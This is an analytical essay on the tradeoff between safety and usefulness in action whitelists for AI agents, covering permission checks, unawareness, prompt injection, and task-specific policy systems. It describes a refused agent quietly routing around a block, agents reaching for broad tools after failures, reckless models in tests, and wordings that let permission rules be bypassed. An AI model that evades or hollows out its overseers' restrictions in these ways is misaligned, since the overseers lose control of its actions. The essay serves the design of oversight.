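# The usefulness cost of restrictive action whitelists for capable AI agents

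## What a whitelist does to an agent's actions

An action whitelist (or allowlist) is a list of the operations that an AI agent may carry out. Anything not on the list is forbidden by default. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers have argued since the 1960s for listing what a program may do instead of what it may not. Whitelists are difficult to apply to AI agents because people hand work to an agent partly to avoid working out every step themselves, and a whitelist requires them to name the steps beforehand. The overseer is the person or organisation that writes the list and answers the agent's requests.

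### The agent loop and the permission check

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that combine a large language model with ordinary software that calls and runs external tools. The model only produces text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, or actions, which are requests in a fixed format to do things such as run a command, open a file or send an email. The software carries out each request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

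*How the agent loop works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The model runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the two relevant files, edits one, and reruns the tests, which pass. Its next reply contains no tool call, which ends the loop. A larger task can require dozens of tool calls, and the model chooses each one based on earlier results, so nobody has a full list of the actions needed when the task begins.

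The permission check happens after the model requests an action and before the action runs. The software compares the request with its rules and then runs the action, refuses it, or pauses and passes the decision to a person, which is called escalation. The model cannot overrule the outcome because, as Anthropic explains, the software enforces the rules, and instructions in the prompt affect only what the model attempts. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. It can still attempt other actions, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

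### A failed data job under each kind of list

Suppose a shop runs a job every night that copies the day's sales into a table used for the managers' morning reports. One night the job fails, and the overseer of the shop's computers has an agent repair it. Her whitelist lets the agent read the job's log, read the files in the job's folder, edit the job's settings, and run the job again. These actions cover the failures she has seen before. Running the job again is enough after a dropped connection, and a moved source file only requires correcting its address in the settings.

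This time the log shows that the job stopped because it found a lock file. The program creates this file when it starts, so that two copies never write to the table at once, and deletes it when it finishes. An earlier run crashed and left its lock file behind. The fix is to delete the file and rerun the job, but the whitelist does not allow the agent to delete files. The overseer did not write the program and did not know that it used a lock.

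Under a strict whitelist, the software blocks unlisted actions and the agent has no way to ask for permission. It can describe the cause in its final message, but the managers don't get their report until somebody deletes the file by hand.

With a blacklist (or denylist), the overseer instead lists what the agent may not do, and everything else is allowed. If her blacklist forbids only deleting tables and sending sales data outside the company, the agent can delete a lock file and finish the job.

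A hybrid design keeps the whitelist but sends unlisted actions to a person for approval. The agent's request to delete the lock then waits for the overseer's answer, which may take some time at night.

Here the whitelist blocks the agent's action, not its ingenuity. If the agent had traced the failure to a previously unknown cause and fixed it by editing the settings, the whitelist would have allowed it.

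Commercial software mixes these designs. Claude Code applies deny rules first, then rules that force a question, then allow rules. Its default is a hybrid design. According to Anthropic, if no rule allows or denies a call that needs approval, the call goes to a function supplied by the developer, which can ask a person. A "don't ask" mode refuses such calls instead, so an agent with a short allow list works under something close to a strict whitelist, although some unlisted calls, such as reading files in the working folder, still run. A "bypass permissions" mode with a few deny rules is close to a blacklist. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe the general pattern as an "approval gate", which applies deny rules, then allow rules, and leaves whatever remains to a human.

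Asking the user is common but no longer the universal default. Four of the five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 asked at least some of the time. By November 2026, Claude Code started interactive terminal sessions in a mode where, according to Anthropic, a second model reviews actions instead of the user.

### Two ways to be wrong

A permission rule can block an action the overseer would have wanted or permit one she would not. Which mistake it makes can depend on facts that no list contains. Deleting the lock fixes the problem if the earlier run has crashed, but if that run is just slow and still writing, deleting the lock lets a second copy start alongside it, and the table may count some sales twice.

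| Design | The earlier run has crashed | The earlier run is still writing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict whitelist | Blocks a wanted action; the job stays broken | Prevents the damage |
| Blacklist with no entry for lock files | Lets the repair through | Permits an unwanted action; sales may count twice |
| Hybrid design | Lets the repair through after a wait, if the person approves | Prevents the damage, if the person refuses |

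The usefulness cost of a restriction is the value lost when it stops, delays or worsens work that the overseer would have wanted done. The broken job in the table's first row and the wait in its last row are both examples. The hybrid design also replaces the rule's error with a possible human error. Whoever receives the request has to find out whether the earlier run is still running, and people tend to check less carefully as requests pile up, which is known as approval fatigue.

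A whitelist can also allow actions that should be blocked, because the software lets a listed action through whatever the circumstances. If "run the job again" is on the list, the agent can rerun the job even when the source file is full of wrong prices.

### Unawareness and uncertainty

The overseer in the example had never thought of lock files. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, a survey of the economic and logical literature, calls this a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. A decision-maker who faces risk can conceive of every relevant possibility and give each a probability. Under ambiguity, she can still conceive of them all but has trouble assigning probabilities. Under unawareness, she cannot conceive of some possibilities. Schipper's example is the sale of a firm. The owner is uncertain whether a lawsuit will come but unaware of a possible innovation, while the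 buyer is uncertain about the innovation but unaware of the possible lawsuit.

It is tempting to treat unawareness as a very low probability, but a short proof by Dekel and colleagues, which Schipper reproduces, shows why the standard model of knowledge has no room for it. That model has a single set S of possible states of the world, and a person knows anything that is true in all of them. Write K(E) for "she knows E" and U(E) for "she is unaware of E", and ask three things of unawareness:

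- If she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it.
- She never knows that she is unaware of E in particular.
- If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

If the overseer is unaware of the lock, then by the third condition she is also unaware of her unawareness. By the first condition, she therefore does not know that she does not know of her unawareness. But by the second condition, it is true in every state that she does not know of it, and she knows whatever is true in every state, which is a contradiction. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅. Nobody in such a model is ever unaware of anything, so theorists who want to represent unawareness have had to add further structure.

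Someone writing a whitelist can't include a specific rule for a case she hasn't foreseen, such as the lock file. But she can know that she has probably missed something, and decide in advance what should happen in cases the list doesn't cover.

Whitelists and blacklists differ in how they treat actions the overseer has not considered. Let A be all the actions the agent could take, C the ones the overseer has considered, and G the ones in C that she approves of. A whitelist permits only G. A blacklist based on the same judgements forbids the rest of C and permits everything else, which is G plus every action in A outside C. If she has considered every action, C equals A and the two lists permit the same actions. Auster and Pavoni (2024) make this point in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, using a formal model of a manager who delegates a choice to an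 expert. In the model, naming the permitted actions is equivalent to naming the forbidden ones under full awareness, but a manager with limited awareness who names only the forbidden ones is exposed to actions she does not anticipate.

Uncertainty by itself does not create this gap. If the overseer knows of an action but is unsure whether it is safe, she still has to classify it as safe or unsafe, and a wrong guess does the same harm under either list. In practice, the gap includes actions she knows of but has not assessed, as well as those she is unaware of. When she writes both an allow list for G and a deny list for the rest of C, a person is asked about exactly the actions in this gap.

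### Why security engineers refuse by default

The classic argument for refusing any action that isn't explicitly permitted comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It starts from the premise that security is a negative requirement. To show that a system prevents all unauthorised use, its designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. One of the tutorial's eight design principles, fail-safe defaults, responds to this problem and is credited to E. Glaser in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion."

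Saltzer and Schroeder give two reasons for denying access by default. First, the designers of a large system will consider some objects inadequately, and denying access to those objects is safer. Second, a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something that should be allowed, which people soon notice because it disrupts their work, while a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to allow something that should be blocked, which may go unnoticed in normal use. A companion principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access. For an agent, that means checking every tool call, since any unchecked route would let it bypass the list.

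The first reason applies equally to AI agents. I expect the second to hold less well, because it assumes that whoever is refused will stop or complain, and a refused agent often looks for another way. If the agent in the example were refused the deletion, it might edit the settings so that the job writes to a new table, which has no lock. The job would then finish without an error, but the morning reports would still draw on the old table, and the overseer might not learn for days that her list lacked an entry. A refusal is a safe failure only if somebody reads the record of refusals. The 1975 paper itself presents its principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and treats a violation as a reason to review the design.

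### An early alignment version: listing effects

In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, brought the same default into AI alignment research, though his list contains effects rather than actions. He wanted to prevent side effects. An agent rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way, because the reward doesn't cover vases and no designer can list everything else the agent should leave alone. Turner proposed to "allow a few effects, and penalize everything else".

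The agent in this scheme divides the world into objects and assigns probabilities to what each one might be. When its behaviour shifts those probabilities, say from "vase" towards "broken vase", it receives a penalty proportional to the shift, unless the change is on the whitelist. The whitelist comes from examples of acceptable changes. In a test on 100 randomly generated grid worlds with moderate perceptual noise, the agent with the whitelist completed every level without a side effect, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases.

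An effect whitelist penalizes the agent for breaking a vase however it does so, whereas an action whitelist permits a listed action even when that action would break the vase. However, the agent needs a good model of the world to work out its penalties, and a large enough reward can outweigh them. Software can check commands against an action whitelist without such a model, and it blocks unlisted ones regardless of the reward. An effect whitelist also gives the agent a reason to prevent unlisted changes that other people cause, a fault TurnTrout calls clinginess. In a comment on the post, the researcher Abram Demski considered this the most damning failure, because a safeguard should not misalign an agent that was aligned before. An action whitelist doesn't create this incentive because it restricts only the agent's own actions.

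Both kinds of list make an agent less useful when they are incomplete, as TurnTrout acknowledged. He wrote that an incomplete whitelist means "missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior", and that it could leave people stuck in a tolerable but inferior future. He suggested that the agent might notice when one forbidden change was blocking many otherwise rewarding plans, and ask a human to add it to the list. In the comments, Victoria Krakovna, another alignment researcher, pointed to a similar existing method from Satinder Singh's laboratory, in which the agent obeys a whitelist of features it may change and can ask about a small number of others. TurnTrout said the agent should be indifferent to whether the human approves such a request, because an agent that wants approval has a reason to manipulate the human.

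## The objection that worthwhile tasks need unlisted actions

The shop's lock file is a small case of a general objection to strict whitelists, which is that an agent good at finding its own way will sooner or later need an action that nobody listed. In steps, the argument is:

1. Much of the value of delegating lies in tasks whose steps the overseer cannot specify in advance.
2. Doing those tasks well takes novel actions, meaning actions she had not conceived of or assessed when she wrote the list.
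3. A strict whitelist excludes novel actions.
4. No listed action is nearly as good.
5. Users can choose less restricted agents, and they will.

Therefore, strict whitelists make agents uncompetitive.

Premises 1 to 4 together describe a loss of usefulness, which would exist even if every agent on the market had the same restrictions. Premise 5 turns that loss into a prediction about what people will buy and use.

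### Who has made the argument

The broad form of the objection is older than today's agents. Arbital's *Safe but useless*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes it as the accusation that a safety measure makes an AI safe only if enforced so strictly that the AI becomes useless. The entry compares this to scissors. Blades just sharp enough to cut paper can still do some damage, and wrapping them in foam rubber makes them safe but unable to cut paper. It also describes an AI that may only report that a given theorem follows from the standard axioms of set theory. People could trust those reports because separate software would verify the proofs, but nobody knows how to use them to save the world. Most buyers have a far lower standard for usefulness than saving the world, and an agent too limited to avert a catastrophe may still be very good at repairing a shop's nightly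 job.

The objection applies especially to task-based AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher, described this kind of system in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) as a highly capable AI that carries out short-term goals its users give it, instead of pursuing long-term plans of its own. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists reasons such a system might be safer: its tasks end, its designers can limit its powers to what the tasks require, and it can question the user before and during the work.

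In the comments on that entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the system's reliance on asking humans questions. He compared it with a system that usually predicts what a human would say and only occasionally asks. A system that always asks needs a human for every medium- or long-term decision, which he wrote "will rapidly become impractical". He also expected that people would consult other AI systems to decide well, and that those systems would need human decisions too, so the effort could grow exponentially rather than by a fixed factor such as 100. Yudkowsky accepted that a cautious system would avoid some harmless effects and make some needless checks, but he thought it might still be much easier to build than a system whose predictions of human judgement were good enough to leave unchecked.

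Christiano's complaint applies most directly to hybrid designs, since an agent under a strict whitelist has no way to ask. The comments on Alex Turner's 2018 proposal, which listed permitted effects instead of actions, are closer to the argument about strict lists. Victoria Krakovna commented that whitelists can be "unnecessarily restrictive". Another commenter argued that users will eventually ask an AI to make money or win a war, and that nobody can do either without causing many side effects. The commenter reasoned that the AI would need a detailed model of what its users value to choose acceptable side effects, and that an AI with such a model could do without a separate safeguard. Turner answered that the safeguard is meant for cases where overseers don't know whether the AI's values are right.

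In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Turner said he was no longer as excited about the prospects of having a very powerful AI "do something pretty good while not changing the world too much". He distinguished this aim of research on limiting an AI's impact from the practical aim of having a robot reach its goal without breaking things in a place where damage is irreversible.

### Routine jobs and unfamiliar ones

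Plenty of delegated work is routine, which counts against premise 1. Most of the shop's failed jobs will need only repairs the overseer has seen before, and on those nights a strict whitelist barely reduces the agent's usefulness to her.

However, premise 1 is about value, and the number of jobs can be a misleading measure of it. Suppose 100 jobs fail in a year. 95 have familiar causes and would each take an employee ten minutes to repair, while the other five have unfamiliar causes and would take four hours each. The familiar failures would take about 16 hours in total and the unfamiliar ones 20, so 5% of the failed jobs account for more than half of the labour an agent could save. Routine work weakens the premise only where rare failures do not also take much longer to repair.

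The overseer also cannot always tell in advance which jobs are easy enough for an agent with a strict whitelist. The lock-file failure looked like any other failed job until the agent read the log.

Premise 1 is also weak because "cannot specify the steps" has two meanings. The overseer may be unable to predict the order of the steps or to name the kinds of step involved. A chess player cannot write down her next forty moves, but the rules of chess define every move a piece may make. Much programming is similar. Nobody can plan the repair of failing tests step by step, but reading files, editing files and running tests may be all it takes. A whitelist has to cover only the kinds of step, not their order, so it can include every action a task needs even if nobody can plan the task in advance.

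### New ideas and novel actions

For the same reason, an agent can often carry out a new idea through ordinary actions, which premise 2 overlooks. The best recent example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof's ideas settled a problem that had been open since 1859, but Alpöge released them as text. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

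Checking the text also took only ordinary actions. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the files. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in them is the Riemann hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and several separately written programs checked the proof. The communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release. In Rubinstein's own tests, a second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend.

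Nobody had to foresee the idea to do this, or even understand all of it. The day after the certification, Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for human readers still left thirteen hypotheses unproved and relied on the Lean files for parts of the argument. An overseer could approve "write files in this folder" and "run Lean on them" years before anyone has the idea that the files will contain. The example concerns the form of the result, not the permissions Claude had while it worked.

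Anthropic had described a related case in August 2026. Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis when asked to, but the attempt led to a new result about the zeros of the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Here even the question Claude answered differed from the one its users had asked. The output was still a written paper, and Claude and a staff member then produced a Lean version of the result.

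Mathematics suits whitelists unusually well because a proof is valuable as soon as people can read it, and because software can establish that it is correct. Much office work shares the first advantage. A translation, a contract review or a design for a new program is also text, and an agent can produce a brilliant one with the same few actions as a dull one. Software can verify less of this work. For example, no program can certify that a contract review has missed nothing, but removing the whitelist would not solve that problem.

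Other work is useful only once the agent has changed something in the world. Suppose the shop's website cannot take payments on a busy Saturday because the network link to its card processor has failed. The agent discovers that an old connection at a disused warehouse still reaches the processor. Sending payments that way would restore sales within minutes, but the agent would have to change how the network routes its traffic and open a firewall on a machine that nobody thought to put on a list. This step is a new kind of effect. The agent can describe the repair in a file or message, but sales will not resume until somebody carries it out.

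Premise 2 is therefore weak for agents that mainly write and calculate, but strong for agents that operate networks, machines or accounts, especially after an unforeseen failure.

### How often a missing entry stops a task

Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, since a strict whitelist blocks whatever it does not list. But a broad entry can cover actions the overseer never thought of. If the shop's overseer had listed "run any command", the agent could have deleted the lock file even though she had never heard of lock files, and it could also have deleted the sales table. The premise holds for lists with narrow entries, and an overseer who writes broad ones instead gives up much of the protection the list was meant to provide.

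Premise 4 is harder to defend, because a familiar method is often good enough. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* discusses an AI that prefers plans similar to those people have already approved. If a user wants a burrito, this AI buys ingredients and cooks them, even if it could assemble one with molecular machinery. If it has to move a box across a room in a video game, it stays on the ground like the human players it has watched, even though it can fly. In both cases the user gets what she wanted. The entry suggests that such an AI might keep to familiar options even when "large new sections of planning space opened up", and describes this as a safety advantage. But the same habit makes the AI less useful when familiar options don't work, as when it can only get the box across a chasm by flying.

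The agent also has to be able to find the substitute. Krakovna noted in her comment to Turner that finding a plan that fully obeys a whitelist can be computationally intractable in a large environment. Even if a permitted route exists, the search for it may take too long for the route to be useful.

When an action isn't on the whitelist, almost any agent can describe the step it would have taken and leave it to a person. This helps most when working out what to do takes much longer than doing it. Tracing a failure to a lock file might take an hour, while deleting the file takes a second, so the agent's message saves the overseer nearly all the work. The fix still has to wait until she reads the message, and in the payment outage that delay accounts for most of the damage.

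A short calculation shows how much substitutes matter in long tasks. Suppose a task has k steps, and each step has a probability u of requiring an action that is both unlisted and essential, so that the agent cannot finish without it. If the steps are independent of each other, the agent finishes only when all k of them avoid the problem, which has the probability

(1 − u)^k.

At u = 1%, the agent has an 82% chance of finishing a 20-step task and a 13% chance of finishing a 200-step task. If nine in ten of the unlisted steps have a listed substitute that works, only one step in a thousand stops the agent, and its chance of finishing the 200-step task rises from 13% to 82%. If a share s of the unlisted steps have substitutes, u(1 − s) replaces u in the formula.

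| Chance of finishing a task of | 20 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of steps unlisted, no substitutes | 82% | 61% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 1% of steps unlisted, nine in ten with a substitute | 98% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

Without substitutes, the agent's chance of finishing a task falls to one in two at 69 steps. For an agent to finish nine in ten of its 200-step tasks, only about one step in 1,900 can be both missing from the list and irreplaceable. That standard is hard to meet when someone has to write the list before the work begins.

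The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose 100 tasks have 200 steps each, and 1% of the 20,000 steps, or 200, are essential but unlisted. If those steps are scattered at random, about 13 tasks contain none and succeed. If they all fall in ten unusual tasks, the other 90 succeed. If every task contains exactly two, none succeed. In real work, unlisted steps probably cluster, because an unfamiliar failure tends to need several unfamiliar actions while a familiar one needs none. The formula then underestimates how many tasks succeed, but the failures are concentrated in the unfamiliar tasks, which may be the most valuable ones. Values for u and s have to come from records of real work, or from benchmarks that compare agents with and without a list.

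By the same arithmetic, the objection becomes stronger as agents improve. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake of its own on 1% of steps. Without a list, it finishes 13% of its 200-step tasks. With a list that blocks it on another 1% of steps, it finishes just under 2%, a loss of about 12 tasks in every 100. An agent that never makes a fatal mistake would finish all 100 without the list and 13 with it, a loss of 87. The list removes the same proportion of successes from both agents, but the better agent has more successes to lose. As an agent makes fewer mistakes of its own, gaps in the list account for a larger share of its failures and may become the main cause.

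### Harmful surprises

Defenders of whitelists can accept this arithmetic and reply that a list blocks harmful unlisted actions as well as useful ones. The company might have stopped using its warehouse connection because it is not secure. If the agent sent Saturday's payments through it, sales would resume, but criminals could collect the customers' card numbers. As with the lock file, nothing on the list distinguishes the safe case from the dangerous one, so a strict whitelist blocks the repair in both.

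Some evidence supports the reply. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of models that had entered real outside systems during tests found biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A reckless agent is most dangerous in situations its overseer did not foresee, because she has written no specific prohibitions for them.

Turner granted that even an ideal version of his whitelist could not align an otherwise unaligned AI, but pointed out that critics could object to an off-switch on the same grounds. He compared giving up a safeguard because it was incomplete to "throwing out the seatbelt" to save weight and gain speed.

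The reply shows that a refusal has benefits as well as costs, but not that the benefits are larger. Whether they are depends partly on how much damage the agent could do. An agent that sorts holiday photographs can take few disastrous actions, so a whitelist that blocks its useful improvisations prevents little harm. A whitelist can prevent more harm when the agent has access to a payment network, where a single step can do lasting damage.

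The other limit is that a new idea may not require a novel action. An agent that is allowed to send emails can send a fraudulent one, so a whitelist can let through harmful new ideas as well as good ones. In the comments on Turner's post, Abram Demski warned that a very intelligent AI can find clever ways to satisfy a restriction while defeating its purpose. The *Conservative concept boundary* entry has a similar warning that a strong enough search for the best plan may find a dangerous option even in a narrow set of approved ones. If both are right, a strict whitelist sacrifices more usefulness and gives the overseer less protection as agents become more capable.

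### Rival products and switched-off restrictions

Premise 5 contains two predictions: that buyers will prefer rival products with fewer restrictions, and that users will keep the product they have and switch its restrictions off.

Commercial pressure supports the first prediction. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a 2025 book about the dangers of advanced AI, laboratories are trying to make their AIs act more independently because it makes business sense and users want it. That explains why unrestricted agents exist, but it does not show that every customer will choose them. RAND has modelled the economic differences between a world that restricts AI to assistive tools and one with agents that can do tasks at least as well as humans and copy themselves. Those worlds differ in far more than permissions, so a gap between them would not show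 how much a whitelist reduces an agent's usefulness.

Buyers also differ in what they count as a better product. A bank that wants an agent to answer customers' questions about their balances may prefer one that can do nothing else, because the bank gains little from giving the agent more freedom and would be responsible for whatever it did. The person who chooses the agent is often not the person who works with it. An employee who loses an afternoon to refused actions may want a different agent, while the employer, who would pay for a leak of customer data, may not.

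Buyers can judge only what they notice, though, which supports premise 5. They can see when a refused action leaves a job unfinished, but the harm a whitelist prevents is much harder to observe. A buyer who compares two agents over a month's trial will probably see several refusals and no disasters, so she may choose the less restricted agent even if the restricted one would have served her better over ten years.

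The second prediction can come true without a rival product. For example, a user who finds the restrictions tiresome can turn on Claude Code's "bypass permissions" mode and stay with the same product. The vendor keeps its customer and the agent has not become uncompetitive, but the whitelist no longer applies, possibly without the knowledge of the person who wrote it. The second prediction therefore supports the conclusion that users tend to turn strict whitelists off, while the conclusion that strict whitelists make agents uncompetitive depends on the first.

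Each problem has its own remedy. An employer that controls its staff's computers can keep the restrictions on by locking the agent's settings, but this doesn't stop a competitor from using a freer agent. A law or industry standard that imposed the same restrictions on every vendor would remove freer agents from the market, but users could still switch the restrictions off unless the law or standard also covered the settings.

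Under either prediction, people who abandon a strict whitelist might still use lists in some form. Most of the commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried asked for some approvals, and the less restricted agent in premise 5 can be a hybrid. In the payment outage, a hybrid agent would have to wait for approval, but it could still restore sales.

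## Listing actions by name, by argument or by criterion

Whether a strict whitelist blocks a novel action depends on how its entries describe actions. In the payment outage, an entry for "change firewall rules" would have allowed the repair, but an entry for "change firewall rules on the web server" would not have. An entry for "make any network change that the agent can reverse within a minute" might have allowed it, if a person or a program could tell whether the change qualified.

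### From one exact command to any command

Each of these entries would have let the shop's agent delete the lock file:

| Entry on the list | What else it permits |
|---|---|
| Delete this one file, named in full | Nothing |
| Delete files in the job's folder whose names end in ".lock" | Deleting other locks in that folder |
| Delete files | Deleting any file the agent's account can reach, including the sales records |
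| Run Python programs | Almost anything the agent's account can do |

Only someone who knew about the lock could have written either of the top two.

Commercial coding agents offer the whole range. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, a rule without an asterisk matches one exact command, and an asterisk stands for any text. The rule "git log *" permits one function of git, a program that tracks versions of files, while "git *" permits all of them. When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, tries to run a command outside its sandbox (a closed-off area of the computer), it compares the command's opening words with a list. OpenAI's *Rules* gives the example of an entry for "gh pr view", which displays a proposed code change. The entry doesn't match if the agent puts an option between "pr" and "view", even though the command still only displays the change.

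Entries like these match the text of a command rather than its effect, so they can be too strict or too loose. Anthropic calls shell rules that try to limit a command's arguments "fragile". A rule meant to allow downloads from the code-hosting site GitHub fails to match if the agent writes "https" instead of "http" or puts an option before the address. The rule "git * main" looks narrow but permits an option that makes git run a program the agent chooses.

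Agents also join several commands into one. Both products split simple chains and check each part, so an agent can't get a forbidden command through by joining it to a permitted one. But if the agent uses a loop, a variable or a wildcard, Codex treats the whole script as a single command. The whitelist entries for the individual commands no longer match, so the agent can be stopped for combining steps that its overseer had approved separately.

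The whitelist entries that permit the most are those for programs that run other programs. In their paper on *Sapien*, a permission system built at Google, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a tool that sends money with one that runs Python. The money tool takes a recipient and an amount, and a rule can limit both. The Python tool takes a whole program as its argument, and no simple rule can establish what an arbitrary program will do. They excluded such a tool from one of their two sets of tests because it would have given the agents blanket powers.

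Many users list such programs anyway. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. The post adds that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which it calls "essentially equivalent in practice". It doesn't specify which group the 5% and the 43% are shares of. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who had written a rule allowed almost any command. If they are shares of those who had written a rule, about half of them did, or 24% of all active users.

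On either reading, a short whitelist often restricts an agent little more than having no whitelist. Users may in effect switch off their restrictions, as predicted, with a single line in the list while the permission system is still running.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes these rules to convenience. When a user enters auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, the software drops rules that allow blanket shell access, interpreters or package managers' "run" commands. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic concedes that its list of overly broad rules is bound to be incomplete. Because the list is a blacklist of whitelist entries, the software does not drop a broad rule that the list omits.

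A broad entry does harm only if the agent uses it, but agents often do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six could complete it. In more than 30% of tasks, six of the models used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones. Three models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, did so in fewer than 10%.

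Temporary faults such as connection errors made agents use broad tools more often. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to a broad tool in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in another 35 after trying two. An overseer who lists Python as a fallback for rare cases should expect some agents to use it whenever an ordinary tool fails.

### Arguments that matter and arguments that don't

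A whitelist that names a tool without limiting its arguments can still allow dangerous actions. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a payment tool that, once whitelisted, lets the model pay any recipient. It proposes sorting arguments by where their values may come from. Some values must come from the user's request, others must come from a particular result of an earlier tool call, and the agent may choose harmless ones freely.

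The source of a value matters because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, imagine a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to her boss. The page has to influence the body of the email but must not influence who receives it.

They prove that no rule for the tool as a whole can allow the honest call and block the attack. The rules they consider make one decision about each call, either ignoring where the arguments came from or blocking the call if any argument came from an untrusted source. In the honest case the email's body comes from the web page, while in an attack the recipient does. Both calls contain untrusted material, so the rule treats them alike. If it blocks both, the user's email isn't sent, and if it allows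 both, the attacker receives the email. A rule that checks each argument separately can allow the honest call and block the attack.

Finer entries thus make an agent both safer and more useful, but someone has to write them. Fan and colleagues used software to label the arguments automatically. On 20 real tools, it assigned the right role to 87.1% of the arguments. It correctly traced where values came from 77.4% of the time. Limits on arguments also don't stop an agent from sending a dangerous message to a permitted recipient.

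### Fixed lists, lists for one task and lists that change

An ordinary phone app does a few fixed things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that this approach fails for agents, because the permissions they need depend on requests that users haven't made yet. An agent asked to look at issue 745 in a software project needs access to that issue and nothing else in the project, but the user's next request may require different access.

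Companies have the same difficulty with people, and they usually give an employee the permissions of a role instead of setting new permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies no longer need this compromise with agents. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when somebody assigns the task.

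The *Sapien* paper shows what each kind of list can do when a user tells a general-purpose assistant to "refund the person who sent me money last week".

- **A fixed list** has to serve every request. If it includes the payment tool, the agent can also send money while it summarises the user's inbox, perhaps because an email told it to. If it leaves the tool out, the agent can't make refunds.
- **A list for the task** can permit two tools, one that reads past transactions and one that sends money. The inbox summary gets a different list with no payment tool. But during the refund, the agent can still send any amount to anyone. Nobody can fill in the recipient beforehand, because the agent learns who it is only by reading the transactions.
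- **A history-dependent policy** requires the agent to read the transactions first. It may then send money only to someone who appears among last week's senders, and only in the amount that person sent.

In Sapien, a language model writes the policy before the agent starts. The model sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker who controls an email or a web page can't influence the policy. Ordinary software then checks every call against it. Tiffany and colleagues report that agents under these policies finished nearly as many tasks as unrestricted agents.

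*Trident* (2026) reaches a similar result with templates. A model chooses from existing rules and may tighten them, for example by lowering a payment cap, but it cannot write new rules or loosen existing ones. The template fixes the form of the rule before the agent reads any data and leaves details such as the payee to be filled in later.

Some requests don't even reveal what kind of work they involve. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to do whatever Alice asks for in an email. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. A model then proposes a policy that also permits reading messages and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model narrows the posting rule to that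 account.

In Progent, a program compares each proposed update to such a policy with the current version and applies the update at once if it permits nothing new. Any expansion needs approval, as 6% of updates did in one set of tests. If a malicious message persuades the model to propose a rule that allows forwarding the inbox, the rule counts as an expansion and the approver can refuse it. The overseer can also set the software to refuse every expansion, which turns the design back into a strict whitelist.

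In these systems, the list depends on what the model can foresee rather than what the overseer can. The shop's overseer had never heard of lock files, but a model that writes a list for "repair last night's failed job" may well have read about them and include their deletion. A generated list can thus permit an action that is new to the overseer, but it still fails when the task needs an action the model didn't foresee. Tiffany and colleagues note that a task can fail when a tool breaks and the policy writer didn't anticipate the workaround, which is also what happened in the payment outage.

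### Lists defined by a criterion

A whitelist can also state a condition that actions must meet instead of naming them. The rule "Submit any proof that Lean accepts" permits proofs that nobody has thought of yet, because Lean can check each one when it is submitted.

A criterion can be applied in advance or to each action as it is proposed. Claude Code has a built-in list of tools that can't modify anything, such as file searches. Anthropic's engineers applied the criterion in advance and wrote down the names, so a new harmless tool stays off the list until they add it. Applying the criterion to each proposed action avoids this delay, but it requires a person, a program or a second model to judge each one.

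Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, worked out how well such a criterion can perform when the agent doesn't share the overseer's goals. They had in mind cases such as a regulator who must accept or reject the merger plan that two companies put forward. In their main model:

1. The overseer announces an eligible set, meaning the proposals she will accept.
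2. The agent finds n candidate solutions, drawn independently from the same distribution. Candidate i is worth xᵢ to the overseer and yᵢ to the agent, and neither value is negative.
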